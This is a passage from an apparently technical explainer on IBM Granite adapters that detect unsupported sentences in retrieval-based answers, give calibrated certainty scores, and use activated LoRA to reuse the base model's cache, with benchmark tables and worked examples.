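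The team then used the detector to choose between two answers to each of the 450 test inputs, one from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B. A random choice contained an unsupported span 52.4% of the time. Picking the answer with fewer detected spans reduced this to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no detected span reduced it to 19.3%, but 122 of the inputs had no such answer. With answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the same rule cut the rate from 9.8% to 4.8%.

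This kind of detector requires an operator to keep a second large model in memory and run every source and answer through it. It also requires paid labeling. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour to label almost 18,000 answers, with two readings of each answer. An adapter removes the need for a second model, and IBM's adapter also needed no human labels.

### From an answer to a set of scores

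The faithfulness adapter that Danilevsky and colleagues released in April 2025 belongs to Granite 3.2 8B. A check has four steps:

1. Software splits the answer into sentences and puts a tag in front of each. The tag is the letter r and a number in angle brackets, starting from 0.
2. The software adds an instruction after the answer, as the last message of the conversation. It asks for a faithfulness range for every tagged sentence, in JSON, a common text format for structured data.
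3. The model's chat template, the fixed layout in which it receives conversations, joins the passages, the conversation and the instruction into one text.
4. The adapter writes a JSON object that pairs every tag with a range, in steps of 0.1 between 0 and 1.

Danilevsky and colleagues call the output both a faithfulness score and a "hallucination risk". A high score means that the passages support the sentence, but the second name could lead a developer to assume the opposite.

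Two outputs are words instead of ranges. The adapter writes "unanswerable" for a sentence which says that the question can't be answered, and "NA" where it can't determine faithfulness, for example because the sentence is very short. A longer invented answer from the shop's assistant shows all the cases:

| Tag | Sentence | Output |
|---|---|---|
| r0 | Sure! | NA |
| r1 | The warranty lasts 24 months from purchase. | 0.9–1.0 |
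| r2 | It also covers limescale damage. | 0.0–0.1 |
| r3 | I can't answer your question about repair costs from these documents. | unanswerable |

Developers want honest replies like the last sentence, but a plain entailment check might score it as unsupported because no passage states it. The separate output lets software treat a refusal differently from a made-up claim.

IBM recommends calling the adapter through its own software library, which splits the answer, checks that the JSON is valid and converts the tags back into positions in the text. A website could then highlight or delete the limescale sentence.

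The adapter cannot assess parts of a sentence separately. It would give "The warranty lasts 24 months and covers limescale damage" a single range, without indicating which half lacks support. RAGTruth's annotators and the fine-tuned Llama mark the unsupported words, which is more useful for editing an answer, although the Llama model's results show that this is hard to do accurately.

### Training on a classifier's labels

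To train the adapter, Danilevsky and colleagues generated synthetic multi-turn conversations in which the replies draw on retrieved passages. The documents came from three public datasets of conversations about texts: the Wikipedia passages of CoQA, MultiDoc2Dial and QuAC. The team then labelled the replies automatically with the entailment-based method of Achintalwar and colleagues. They kept a tenth of the data for validation and trained an adapter of rank 8 with a learning rate of 0.00001, which scales each adjustment to the weights.

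The classifier behind these labels is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model far smaller than Granite. Achintalwar and colleagues trained it on two standard entailment datasets, MultiNLI and SNLI, and on about 22,500 synthetic examples they made from question-answering data. On nine collections of generated or paraphrased text, its AUROC ranged from 0.751 to 0.892 and averaged 0.822, about the same as the 0.815 average of an 11-billion-parameter model. The classifier's average fell to 0.776 when it was trained without the synthetic examples and to 0.748 when it was trained on them alone. These results are good for a small model, but a classifier with an AUROC of 0.82 still mislabels many sentences.

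How much this harms the adapter depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, so an adapter can end up more accurate than its labels. But if the classifier makes a systematic mistake, such as regularly giving low scores to sentences that combine two passages, the adapter learns to do the same. Achintalwar and colleagues also found that their detectors were often overconfident. If the adapter's ranges follow the classifier's probabilities, as seems likely, the adapter may be overconfident too, in which case people would judge fewer than 90% of the sentences it scores at 0.9 to be supported.

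IBM has published one direct comparison between an adapter and the classifier that labelled its training data. IBM's *Granite RAG 3.0 8b* is an earlier experimental adapter that writes an answer and marks each sentence as high or low risk in the same output. On BEGIN, a public set of replies with labels for faithfulness, it compared with its teacher as follows:

| Class | F1, classifier | F1, adapter |
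|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| No hallucination | 0.531 | 0.493 |

The adapter did slightly worse than the classifier on both classes and had the same weakness with supported replies. This is consistent with the errors carrying over, though similar F1 scores don't prove that the models fail on the same sentences. The later adapter for Granite 3.2 has a newer base model and a different output format, so its performance doesn't necessarily have the same upper limit.

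### The result on RAGTruth

Danilevsky and colleagues tested the adapter on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. RAGTruth scores whole answers, while the adapter scores sentences, so they counted an answer as hallucinated if at least one sentence scored below 0.1. The kettle answer counts as hallucinated because of its second sentence. They took the other results in the table from Niu and colleagues. The last column, recall divided by precision, is the number of answers the checker flagged for every answer that people had marked.

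| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flags per marked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 18.8 | 84.4 | 30.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 33.2 | 90.6 | 45.6 | 2.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 35.0 | 58.0 | 43.7 | 1.7 |
| LMvLM | 18.7 | 76.9 | 30.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned | 61.6 | 76.3 | 68.2 | 1.2 |
| IBM's adapter | 67.6 | 77.4 | 72.2 | 1.1 |

LMvLM has one language model question another about its claims to find inconsistencies. The published F1 for GPT-4 Turbo seems to be wrong, since a precision of 33.2 and a recall of 90.6 give an F1 of 48.6. The difference doesn't change the ranking of the best two.

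The prompted models found most of the faulty answers but also flagged many good ones. Two-thirds of GPT-4 Turbo's flags were false alarms, so a shop that removed every flagged answer would lose two good answers for each bad one. The adapter missed 23% of the faulty answers, compared with 9% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only about a third of its flags were false alarms. For a shop that would rather lose good answers than show a customer a faulty one, GPT-4 Turbo's higher recall might still be worth the extra false alarms.

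The threshold also affects the balance between false alarms and missed errors. If one flagged sentence fails the whole answer, false alarms add up quickly. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of supported sentences, with independent errors, will fail 18% of fully supported ten-sentence answers. Flagging only sentences that score below 0.1 reduces these false alarms, but it passes sentences scoring 0.1 to 0.2 that a careful reader would probably reject. Danilevsky and colleagues report results only for this threshold, so a developer who wants higher recall would have to test other values.

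The adapter's advantage over the fine-tuned Llama is small and comes almost entirely from precision. Judging from GPT-3.5 Turbo's figures, at most about 200 of the 900 test answers contained a marked span, so the adapter and Llama's 1.1-point difference in recall amounts to about two answers. But Llama had trained on human labels from the same benchmark, RAGTruth, which is not among the datasets that Danilevsky and colleagues list for the adapter. The adapter matched Llama after training on machine labels and other documents, and with 8 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, which is a good result. Its newer base model probably helped, since Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Granite 3.2 from 2025.

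The test answers came from the six models of 2023, not from Granite, so the adapter can evidently check other models' writing. IBM had advised against that use for its earlier adapter. The test did not measure how well the new adapter detects Granite's own fabrications, which matters more for an evaluator that runs on Granite.

The competing checkers were also old by April 2025. Both prompted judges date from 2023, and newer judge models may do much better. SelfCheckGPT used three extra samples instead of 20. The table leaves out the entailment classifier that supplied the adapter's labels, so it doesn't show whether the adapter improved on that classifier.

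### What the sentence tags do to the cache

The April 2025 adapter is an ordinary LoRA and has to process the passages, question and answer again with or without the tags, so the tags add only a few tokens to that pass.

Tags are a problem for any adapter that reuses the base model's KV cache, because the entries for a token depend on all the tokens before it. In the cached answer, "The warranty lasts" directly follows the marker that opens the model's reply. In the numbered version, the first tag comes in between, so the entries for "The" and every later token are different. An adapter could at best reuse the cache up to the first tag, and would have to process the whole answer again with the tags.

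This takes less computation than a full second prefill if the passages are long and come before the answer. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, the average context is about twice as long as the average answer, so roughly a third of the text would need processing again. With a fifty-page contract as the source, the share would be tiny. Putting the instruction at the end also helps, because an instruction at the beginning would change the cache entries for everything after it.

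IBM had already published a format that leaves the answer unchanged. In its release of experimental checks for *Granite 3.0 8B Instruct*, the adapter starts from a short marker after the finished answer and writes one letter, Y for hallucination or N for none. Because the input is the existing conversation plus the marker, an adapter that can read the base model's cache could reuse all of it. One letter is also faster to write than a JSON object with an entry for every sentence. But the shop could not tell from a single Y for the kettle answer that the sentence about 24 months is fine and only the limescale claim needs to be removed.

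## The certainty adapter and its training, 2024 to 2025

IBM trained its certainty adapter, like its faithfulness adapter, on another model's output, in this case that of a small network that takes the base model's internal state as input. Kapoor and colleagues had trained an adapter directly on graded answers, but IBM used graded answers to train the small network and then trained the adapter to reproduce the network's percentages.

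### From Granite 3.0 to Granite 3.2

IBM uploaded the first version, *granite-uncertainty-3.0-8b-lora*, around October 2024 for Granite 3.0 8B. Its weights take up 8.54 megabytes, about one two-thousandth of what the base model needs at two bytes per weight. This version scored only finished answers. It required a fixed system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that described the model as "a cautious assistant". In IBM's sample code, the adapter stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so the answer came from a slightly altered version of Granite.

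By December 2024, IBM had combined the certainty check with a hallucination check and a safety check in one adapter. The combined adapter did no worse than three separate adapters on 400 validation examples for each check. A version for Granite 3.1, *granite 3.1 8b lora intrinsics v0.1*, followed on 17 December.

For Granite 3.2, IBM returned to a separate certainty adapter, which it released in April 2025 alongside the faithfulness adapter. In IBM Research's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct*, the unmodified base model writes the answer and the adapter only scores it. The adapter no longer needs the system prompt that was previously required, and it can also score a question that has no answer yet. IBM still called the adapter experimental and advised against using it in real deployments.

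### From graded answers to a ten-step score

Greenewald and colleagues describe the training in these steps:

1. Granite answers questions from many public datasets, and each answer receives a grade of correct or incorrect.
2. Granite reads the question and its answer again, followed by "Is the above answer correct?" and the options yes and no. It generates one token.
3. Software saves the model's last-layer state for that token, which is a long vector of numbers, together with the grade.
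4. A three-layer network learns to predict the grade from the vector.
5. The team measures the network's ECE on held-out data and picks the temperature that makes it smallest. The ECE on test data is then 0.02.
6. The network scores the answers in all the datasets, and software rounds each probability to one of ten values: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.
7. The adapter learns to write the rounded value after a short marker that opens a "certainty" turn in the conversation.

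The three-layer network is a probe, like the one Kapoor and colleagues trained. Suppose Granite answers "24 months" to the kettle question and the answer is graded "correct". From the saved vector, the probe estimates a 74% chance that the answer is correct. A temperature of 1.4 lowers this to 68%, which rounds to 65%. The adapter therefore learns to write 65% for this answer, even though it was right. A wrong answer with a similar vector would get a similar target. The grades influence the adapter only through the probe, which has learned how often answers with such vectors are correct.

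The questions came from 20 datasets, including trivia, commonsense puzzles, medical exam questions, maths word problems and questions about molecules. Some datasets supply a passage with each question, so training also covered answers based on documents.

The grading may be a weak point. For free-form answers, Greenewald and colleagues followed the Thermometer procedure, in which Shen and colleagues graded by word overlap with a reference answer. If IBM kept that grading, the ECE of 0.02 partly measures agreement with a crude grader. Long, correct answers that share few words with the reference would count as wrong, and the probe would learn to give them low scores.

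IBM credits Thermometer for the calibration, but these steps use ordinary temperature scaling, without Thermometer's prediction of a temperature for each new task. IBM seems to have taken only the yes-or-no question from Thermometer and applied it to multiple-choice answers as well.

### Why the adapter copies a probe

The adapter is easier to deploy than the probe, which IBM could have released instead because it already produces a calibrated probability. The probe takes numbers from inside the model as input, and software that serves language models normally returns only text. An operator would have to modify the serving software to extract those numbers and run the extra yes-or-no prompt after every answer. The adapter requires only a marker after the answer and one generated token, and it can run on any server that supports LoRA adapters.

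*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe as a teacher for the same reason. The researchers replaced the confidence statements in a model's own answers with a probe's scores, then fine-tuned the model on the edited answers. Across two model families and four sets of factual questions, the probe's scores were far better calibrated than the models' original stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar difference on forecasting questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probability. Forecasts with a stated probability of 93% were right 70% of the time.

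Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given text, so the adapter also needs a percentage to copy. The probe supplies intermediate percentages, which the grades can't because they only record whether an answer was right. If IBM had written the grades as 95% and 5%, the adapter would have learned to write 95% whenever an answer was more likely right than wrong.

*ConfTuner* (2025) removes the need for a probe by using a different loss, a version of the Brier score, to train a model's stated confidence directly on grades. Like the loss that Kadavath and colleagues used, this score is best on average when the stated confidence matches the true success rate, so the model can learn from grades alone to choose the closest available number.

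*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead samples ten answers to each question, grades them, and turns the number of correct ones into a target between 5% and 95%. The planned experiment trained only on questions whose most common answer was right. It gave a negative result, so the researchers changed the method.

Copying a probe may also weaken the adapter's ability to rank answers. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, an adapter trained directly on grades did better on open-ended questions than a probe on the frozen model. IBM's adapter can also change the model's internal states, but it is trained only to match the probe. IBM's probe has one advantage over the probe in those tests, because Granite reads the yes-or-no question before the software saves its state. IBM's published MMLU results compare the adapter with the base model, not with an adapter trained on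 grades, so the size of any loss is unknown.

### What the rounding loses

In the percentages from 05% to 95%, the second digit is always 5. The first digit therefore determines the score, and IBM's sample code reads only that digit, *d*, and computes 5 + 10*d*.

Rounding moves a score by at most five percentage points and need not harm calibration. If the probe is well calibrated and its scores are spread evenly between 60% and 70%, about 65% of those answers will be right, which matches their rounded score. The loss is more serious at the ends of the scale. Scores of 91% and 99% both become 95%, although the first answer is nine times as likely to be wrong. A company that wants to send customers unreviewed answers only when the risk of error is below 2% cannot set that threshold with rounded scores.

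The adapter also copies the probe imperfectly. Greenewald and colleagues found that its digit differed from the probe's rounded digit by 0.50 on average, or about five percentage points, and by 0.49 for an activated version. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how widely the targets varied. An adapter that matched the probe on half the answers and missed by one step on the rest would average 0.50, but so would one that always wrote 6 if half the targets were 6 and half were 7. The figures also measure agreement with the probe, not with the grades.

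A developer with access to the token probabilities could get finer scores. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) averages the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If IBM's adapter gave 50% to the digit 6, 40% to 7 and 10% to 8, the certainty would be 65% using the most probable digit and 71% using the weighted average. IBM trained its adapter to write one digit, so a developer would need to check the calibration of these averages before relying on them.

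### Scoring an answer or only a question

To score an answer, the software puts the certainty marker after it. To predict success beforehand, it puts the marker directly after the question.

The two scores estimate different probabilities. For a question *Q* and possible answers *a*, the chance of success before the model answers is

P(success | Q) = Σₐ P(a | Q) · P(correct | Q, a)

Suppose Granite would answer the kettle question with "24 months" 80% of the time and "12 months" 20% of the time, and that "24 months" has a 90% chance of being correct and "12 months" a 10% chance. The score for the question alone should be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which rounds to 75%. If Granite then writes "12 months", the score for the finished answer should be far lower. The earlier score averages over both answers, so it doesn't reflect that Granite gave the worse one.

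Scoring certainty before generation lets the system act without first spending computation on an answer. Danilevsky and colleagues suggest sending questions with low certainty to a larger model. After generation, the system could also withhold a low-scoring answer or show the score to the user. They had not implemented any of these uses.

There is less evidence for the early score. The training steps that Greenewald and colleagues describe all include a finished answer, and the published calibration results don't separate the two uses. Kadavath and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict success from questions alone, but they trained a predictor specifically for that, and it was often poorly calibrated on new tasks.

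### The test on MMLU

IBM tested the adapter on the exam questions of MMLU, which it had not used for training. Danilevsky and colleagues report these results for Granite 3.2:

| ECE | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Average over subjects | 0.20 | 0.064 |
| Worst subject | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The base model's certainty differed from its accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points in its worst subject, which makes the score useless as a probability. The adapter's worst error was ten points. A company may care more about the worst error than the average, because its own questions could resemble the worst subject.

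Calculating ECE separately for each subject also means that the adapter can't get a low ECE by giving every answer the same score, provided accuracy differs between subjects. If Granite answered 85% of questions correctly in one subject and 45% in another, a constant score of 65% would have an ECE of 0.20 in both. If accuracy varied this much, the adapter must have given lower scores in harder subjects. But it might still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones within a subject. AUROC would measure that ability, but IBM reports only ECE.

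The average ECE of 0.064 may overstate the adapter's calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated checker scores 100 answers, 20 each at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. Its expected ECE is about 0.07, because the share of correct answers in each group will differ somewhat from the score by chance. Many MMLU subjects have little more than 100 questions, so much of the reported error could be due to chance.

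The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret because Danilevsky and colleagues don't say how they obtained the base model's certainty. They could have used the probability of the chosen letter or asked for a percentage, and earlier studies found large differences between such methods. Danilevsky and colleagues also report that "zero-shot performance" on MMLU stayed at an average of 89%, but they don't say what the percentage counts.

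IBM gives the same five numbers for the Granite 3.2 adapter (the four in the table and the 89%) as for the earlier Granite 3.0 adapter. Two adapters for different base models would be very unlikely to match on all five, so IBM probably carried the results over. If so, the published test supports the training method but doesn't measure the calibration of the Granite 3.2 adapter.

### From exam questions to long answers

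Each MMLU answer is one of four letters and is either right or wrong. The training data also included multiple-choice exam questions in medicine and elementary science, so MMLU provided new questions in a familiar format. MMLU has no retrieved passages, so it does not test certainty in RAG.

The meaning of a 65% certainty is less clear for a long answer. If an answer makes ten independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. The adapter could report 95% for a typical claim or 60% for the whole answer, and which one it learns depends on how the grader treats an answer with one mistake. The adapter also gives only one score, so a customer who sees 55% beside the kettle answer can't tell whether the doubt concerns the 24 months or the limescale.

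Later work suggests that calibration gets harder as answers get longer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested more than ten methods that use a model's internal representations, on 347,496 reasoning traces from six models, in areas such as medicine, finance, law and mathematics. The best ECE was 0.148 and the best AUROC was 0.672, but no method achieved both. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* found that on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its probe still ranked answers usefully but its percentages were no longer accurate. Neither study tested IBM's adapter, but the adapter's teacher is also a probe, so developers who want to score long answers should first check the adapter's calibration on them.

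### The limits IBM states

Danilevsky and colleagues warn that scores may seem biased towards the middle of the scale. They argue that people tend to be overconfident, while a calibrated model will seldom give very high or very low scores. This is true only of a checker with limited information, since one that could always recognise a correct answer would give only scores of 0% and 100% and still be perfectly calibrated. More convincingly, they add that an 8-billion-parameter model may miss errors that are obvious to people, and that the adapter has to extrapolate from the questions in its training data. If most scores fall between 55% and 75%, a company that accepts only answers above 80% will reject most of its correct answers too.

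Refusals score low even when they are correct, so a system that sends every low-scoring answer to a larger model will send refusals too. That can help if the larger model knows the answer. But if a shop allows only answers from its own documents and they don't cover the question, the larger model should also refuse. Checking answerability first would avoid the extra call.

A correct answer that is absent from the documents can still score high, because the model's own knowledge counts too. The training pipeline grades answers on whether they are correct, and Granite can answer correctly from a passage about something that was never in its training data. This doesn't fit Soule and Bergmann's description, in *IBM Granite 3.3*, of the score as the extent to which the model's training data supports the response.

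Danilevsky and colleagues also point out that calibration applies to answers in aggregate, and that individual questions written to trick the model may get surprising scores. Scores can also mislead on ordinary questions. Suppose the answers scored at 75% are half product questions, of which 95% are right, and half legal questions, of which 55% are right. The score is calibrated for the mixture, but a law firm relying on it would overestimate the accuracy of these legal answers by 20 percentage points.

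### Whether the score applies to other models

IBM's strictest limit is that the adapter should score only answers from its own base model, generated with or without the adapter switched on. Danilevsky and colleagues justify this by calling certainty "inherently an intrinsic property of a model and its abilities". But Kapoor and colleagues found that Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama's answers were right, which suggests otherwise.

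But in that experiment Mistral had trained on Llama's graded answers, whereas IBM's adapter has trained only on Granite's, so its percentages reflect how often Granite is right. Suppose Granite answers 45% of some type of chemistry question correctly and a stronger model answers 85%. The adapter might score the stronger model's answers at around 45%, 40 points too low. It also reads the answer, so it may score some of the better answers higher, but its training data doesn't reflect the stronger model's success rate. IBM's warning is therefore reasonable for this adapter's percentages, although IBM's explanation goes further than the evidence.

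Thermometer's success across model sizes doesn't settle the matter, because each of the larger models still supplied its own probabilities. IBM's *Granite Core Library* has separate certainty adapters for four Granite models, but that doesn't settle it either. A LoRA adapter works only with the base weights used in its training, so IBM would need a separate one for each model in any case.

A direct test would have the Granite adapter score graded answers from another model. If AUROC stayed the same and only ECE got worse, a new temperature might be enough to correct the percentages. If AUROC fell as well, the adapter would probably be relying on patterns specific to Granite's answers, and the operator would need to retrain it on the other model's answers.

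## Activated adapters that start after the answer, 2025

An ordinary LoRA can't use the base model's KV cache, so each evaluator has to process the whole conversation again, even if it outputs only a single digit.

Greenewald and colleagues argue against training one adapter for all the tasks and leaving it on throughout, although this would avoid these passes. Such an adapter would also write the answers, probably worse than the unmodified base model would. It would be harder to train than an adapter for one task, and adding a new check would mean retraining the whole adapter.

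Greenewald and colleagues proposed an alternative, activated LoRA (aLoRA), which changes the weights only from a chosen token onward. They posted the first version of the paper on 16 April 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The idea comes from where instructions are placed in a prompt. If "Check the answer against the passages" comes before the passages, it affects the keys and values of every later token, so a different instruction requires processing the passages again. If the instruction comes last, the same cache works for any number of instructions, but the model processes the passages before it receives the task. An ordinary LoRA, like an early instruction, affects the passages' keys and values, so it can't reuse the base model's cache. aLoRA is meant to keep the reusable cache of a late instruction without losing the accuracy of a trained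 adapter.

### Adapting only the last tokens

Let the rows of *X* be the vectors of the tokens in a conversation. An ordinary LoRA computes the keys of all of them with the changed weights:

K = X(W + Δ)

Here Δ is the low-rank update. An activated adapter divides the tokens into *X₁*, which come before activation, and *X₂*, which come after it:

K = [ X₁W ; X₂(W + Δ) ]

The semicolon means the second block of rows is below the first. Queries and values have the same form, each with its own *W* and Δ. In the kettle example, *X₁* contains the passages, the question and the answer about limescale, and *X₂* contains only the request for a verdict and the verdict. The base model's cache already contains the product *X₁W*.

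Each adapter has an invocation sequence, a short run of tokens that marks for the software where *X₂* begins. The certainty adapter's sequence is four tokens long and consists of a marker that opens a role name, the word "certainty", and a marker that closes the role name. The model's chat template uses the same markers to introduce the user and the assistant, so the verdict becomes a separate turn in the conversation. In the published implementation, the changed weights apply from the second token of the sequence.

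The invocation sequence marks where the adapter starts, though software could record this in some other way. The word "certainty" in the sequence also works as a very short prompt, and the extra tokens give the adapter more computation before it generates any output. IBM's software normally inserts the sequence, but in principle the base model could write it and start a check without outside software.

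### Why the cache remains valid

Suppose activation starts at token *s*. Greenewald and colleagues prove that all internal states before *s* are identical in the base model and the adapted model. The proof goes through the layers by induction:

1. In the first attention layer, both models start from the same token vectors. Before *s* they also use the same weights, so they compute the same queries, keys and values.
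2. A token's attention output depends only on itself and earlier tokens. For a token before *s*, all of these are unadapted, so the output is the same too. The rest of the layer processes each token separately with the same weights, and therefore gives the same result.
3. If the states before *s* are the same after one layer, the next layer receives the same input, and steps 1 and 2 apply again.

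The states are therefore the same in every layer, and so are the cached keys and values. The argument fails at step 1 for an ordinary LoRA. Step 2 would fail in a model whose tokens could attend to later ones, because the invocation sequence would change the states of the answer before it.

This equality is exact, so reusing the cache does not make the adapter less accurate. Any loss of accuracy must come from not being able to adapt the earlier tokens.

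After the verdict, the base model can continue from its own cache as it stood at token *s*. If the verdict is to stay in the conversation, the base model has to process the verdict's few tokens itself, because the adapter computed their keys and values with changed weights.

### Counting the operations

Greenewald and colleagues compare the computation needed before an adapter can generate its first token. Let *C* be the number of tokens in the base model's cache and *N* the number of new input tokens. An attention layer compares the query of each token it processes with all available keys. The activated adapter processes only the *N* new tokens, so it makes about *N*(*C* + *N*) comparisons, or roughly *CN* if *N* is much smaller than *C*. An ordinary LoRA processes all *C* + *N* tokens, so it makes about (*C* + *N*)² comparisons.

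Take 10,000 cached tokens and 20 new ones. The ordinary adapter needs 10,020², or about 100.4 million comparisons in each attention head, and the activated adapter needs 10,000 × 20, or 200,000. The ratio is about 500. Each adapter also has to store keys and values for the tokens it processes. For one evaluator and for five, the totals are:

| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, one evaluator | 100.4 million | 0.2 million |
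| Comparisons, five evaluators | 502 million | 1 million |
| Extra tokens in the cache, one evaluator | 10,020 | 20 |
| Extra tokens in the cache, five evaluators | 50,100 | 100 |

If the cache takes 130 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for an 8-billion-parameter model, five ordinary evaluators would need 6.5 gigabytes of extra cache, and five activated ones would need 13 megabytes. The ordinary evaluators need the most memory when they run together, because an operator who runs them one after another can delete each cache before starting the next. The extra computation is the same either way.

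The figure of 500 is approximate. A token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which halves the comparisons in a full pass but hardly changes the number for the last 20 tokens, so a stricter count gives a ratio of about 250. The rest of each layer's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed, so its ratio is 10,020 to 20, or about 500. The measured speed-up was much smaller, a little over 20-fold for most models on the longest prompts that Greenewald and colleagues timed. Both kinds of adapter still have to generate their verdicts one token at a time.

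The calculation also assumes that the base model has already processed the conversation. If an answerability check runs before the base model has processed the passages, the activated adapter has to process them as well. It does so with the base model's weights, so the base model can reuse the resulting cache entries when it writes the answer. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) describes this reuse in both directions in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

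The saving would be far smaller for IBM's faithfulness adapter than for the certainty adapter, which leaves the answer unchanged. The faithfulness adapter adds sentence tags to the answer, so it can't reuse the cached version. If the answer takes up the last 300 of the 10,000 tokens, and the tags and instruction add 100 more, an activated version would have to process about 400 tokens, compared with 10,100 for the ordinary adapter. That is still about a 25-fold reduction.

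### Training with part of the adapter switched off

A training example for an activated adapter pairs a conversation with the output that should follow it, such as the digit 6 for a certainty of 65%. Software adds the invocation sequence to the conversation, and training adjusts the adapter to make that output more probable. The only difference from ordinary LoRA training is a mask that switches the adapter off for all tokens before the invocation sequence. The base model's keys and values for the conversation are therefore fixed inputs in both training and later use.

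IBM released its training code as a package called *Activated LoRA (aLoRA)*. Greenewald and colleagues later contributed an implementation to PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters, so developers who don't use Granite can use the method too.

The mask prevents the adapter from changing the keys and values of the conversation it evaluates. An ordinary faithfulness adapter could change those of "limescale damage" in the kettle conversation so that they carry a signal such as "no passage mentions this". Its queries would then only have to pick up that signal when it writes its verdict. An activated adapter has to use the keys and values the base model computed. It can change the queries it uses to read them, but a low-rank update can shift those queries in only a few directions. If the information is spread over more directions than that, the adapter will miss part of it.

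Greenewald and colleagues use this to explain why activated adapters may need a higher rank. In the first versions of the paper, they wrote that every activated adapter had needed a higher rank than its ordinary counterpart, and that a rank of 32, which still keeps the adapter small, was usually enough. In the later version, they keep the explanation but call a gap as large as 8 versus 32 the exception.

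For the same reason, it is better to activate the adapter at the invocation sequence than at the first token of the verdict. The sequence's tokens have their own adapted keys and values, so they can collect information from the conversation in one layer and pass it on in the next.

The method depends on the base model having stored the information the evaluator needs. In their conference slides, Greenewald and colleagues hypothesize that modern models form "universal-like" representations of a text, which can be adapted to many tasks afterwards. This is plausible for certainty, since even a small probe can extract a useful estimate of it from the base model's states. For other tasks, only a comparison with ordinary adapters can show how much of the needed information is missing.

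### Seven tasks on four models

The broadest comparison covers seven tasks that Greenewald and colleagues picked at random from a collection of 1,000. They first removed tasks with too little data, very open-ended instructions or results no better than chance. Four of the seven were multiple-choice tasks, such as classifying hateful posts in Bengali or answering physics questions. In the other three, the model wrote free text, such as a rewritten Hindi sentence, and a language model compared the output with a reference.

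The team trained both kinds of adapter for each task on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tried every combination of four ranks and five learning rates and kept the one that did best on validation data. This took 1,120 training runs and produced 28 pairs of results. On average the ordinary adapters scored 0.6 percentage points higher. The median difference was zero, and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.8, so the data provide no evidence of a real difference.

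The published scores don't show that the two methods are equally good either. The differences within pairs are so large that a 95% confidence interval calculated from these scores runs from about 6.5 points worse to 5.4 points better for the activated adapters. Some test sets were tiny. The physics set had 18 questions, so one answer changes the score by 5.6 points, and a computer science set had only about a dozen.

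The most extreme results came from test sets of about 650 examples, so small test sets don't explain them. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary adapter scored 86.1% on the Hindi task and the activated one 35.2%. On another task, writing questions about social situations, the ordinary adapter scored 52.0% and the activated one 88.9%. Gaps this large probably mean that one of the training runs went badly, which can happen with either method.

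The activated adapters' results also differed by type of task, which the average doesn't show. They were 3.1 points better on multiple choice and 5.4 points worse on free text. The multiple-choice figure is more relevant to evaluators, because an evaluator's verdict is more like a multiple-choice answer. But nearly all of that lead comes from three of the 16 pairs, which is a poor basis for expecting the same gain elsewhere.

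### Four adapters for Granite

Greenewald and colleagues also trained activated versions of several adapters that IBM had already released for Granite 3.2 8B, using the same training data. The ordinary versions were already well tuned, which makes this a harder test. The activated adapters had rank 32 and changed the query, key and value matrices in every layer.

| Task and measure | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
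|---|---|---|
| Certainty: average error in ten-point steps (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Answerability on SQuADRun: F1 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| Answerability on MT-RAG: F1 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Query rewriting: recall in the first five passages | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Jailbreak detection: share of attacks found | 89.8% | 86.3% |

The certainty result is the weakest evidence of the five, because it shows only agreement with the probe. Two adapters can have the same average error and still differ in calibration. An adapter whose digits average half a step too high adds five points of overconfidence, while one that is too high as often as it is too low may add none. Nothing suggests that the activated adapter is worse calibrated than the ordinary one, but testing that would require graded answers.

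Answerability has proper labels. SQuADRun contains single questions with a passage, and MT-RAG contains longer conversations with retrieved documents. The F1 scores in the table are weighted averages over answerable and unanswerable questions. The gain on SQuADRun comes mainly from unanswerable questions, of which the activated adapter identified 81.1% and the ordinary one 68.0%. But the activated adapter also wrongly rejected more of the answerable questions, 16.7% compared with 12.8%. On MT-RAG the two were practically equal. The training documents came from one of MT-RAG's collections, so the activated adapter did better only on the unfamiliar material, though with a single comparison of each kind this could be chance.

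Query rewriting turns a follow-up such as "And does it cover limescale?" into a question that makes sense on its own, for use by a search system. On questions that depended on earlier turns, the activated adapter retrieved slightly fewer relevant passages at most settings, losing three points at worst. The faithfulness of the final answers across all questions was the same, at 0.81.

Greenewald and colleagues also tested how well the adapters detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules. All the test prompts came from datasets not used in training. The researchers see very little difference between the two adapters, and overall accuracy was close, at 92.5% for the activated adapter and 94.3% for the ordinary one. But the activated adapter missed 13.7% of the attacks and the ordinary one 10.2%, which is about a third more misses. The 3,282 test prompts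 seem to have been roughly half attacks, so the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, though another training run might have closed it. An operator who relies on such a check for safety should measure the miss rate before switching to the faster activated adapter.

### The missing faithfulness result

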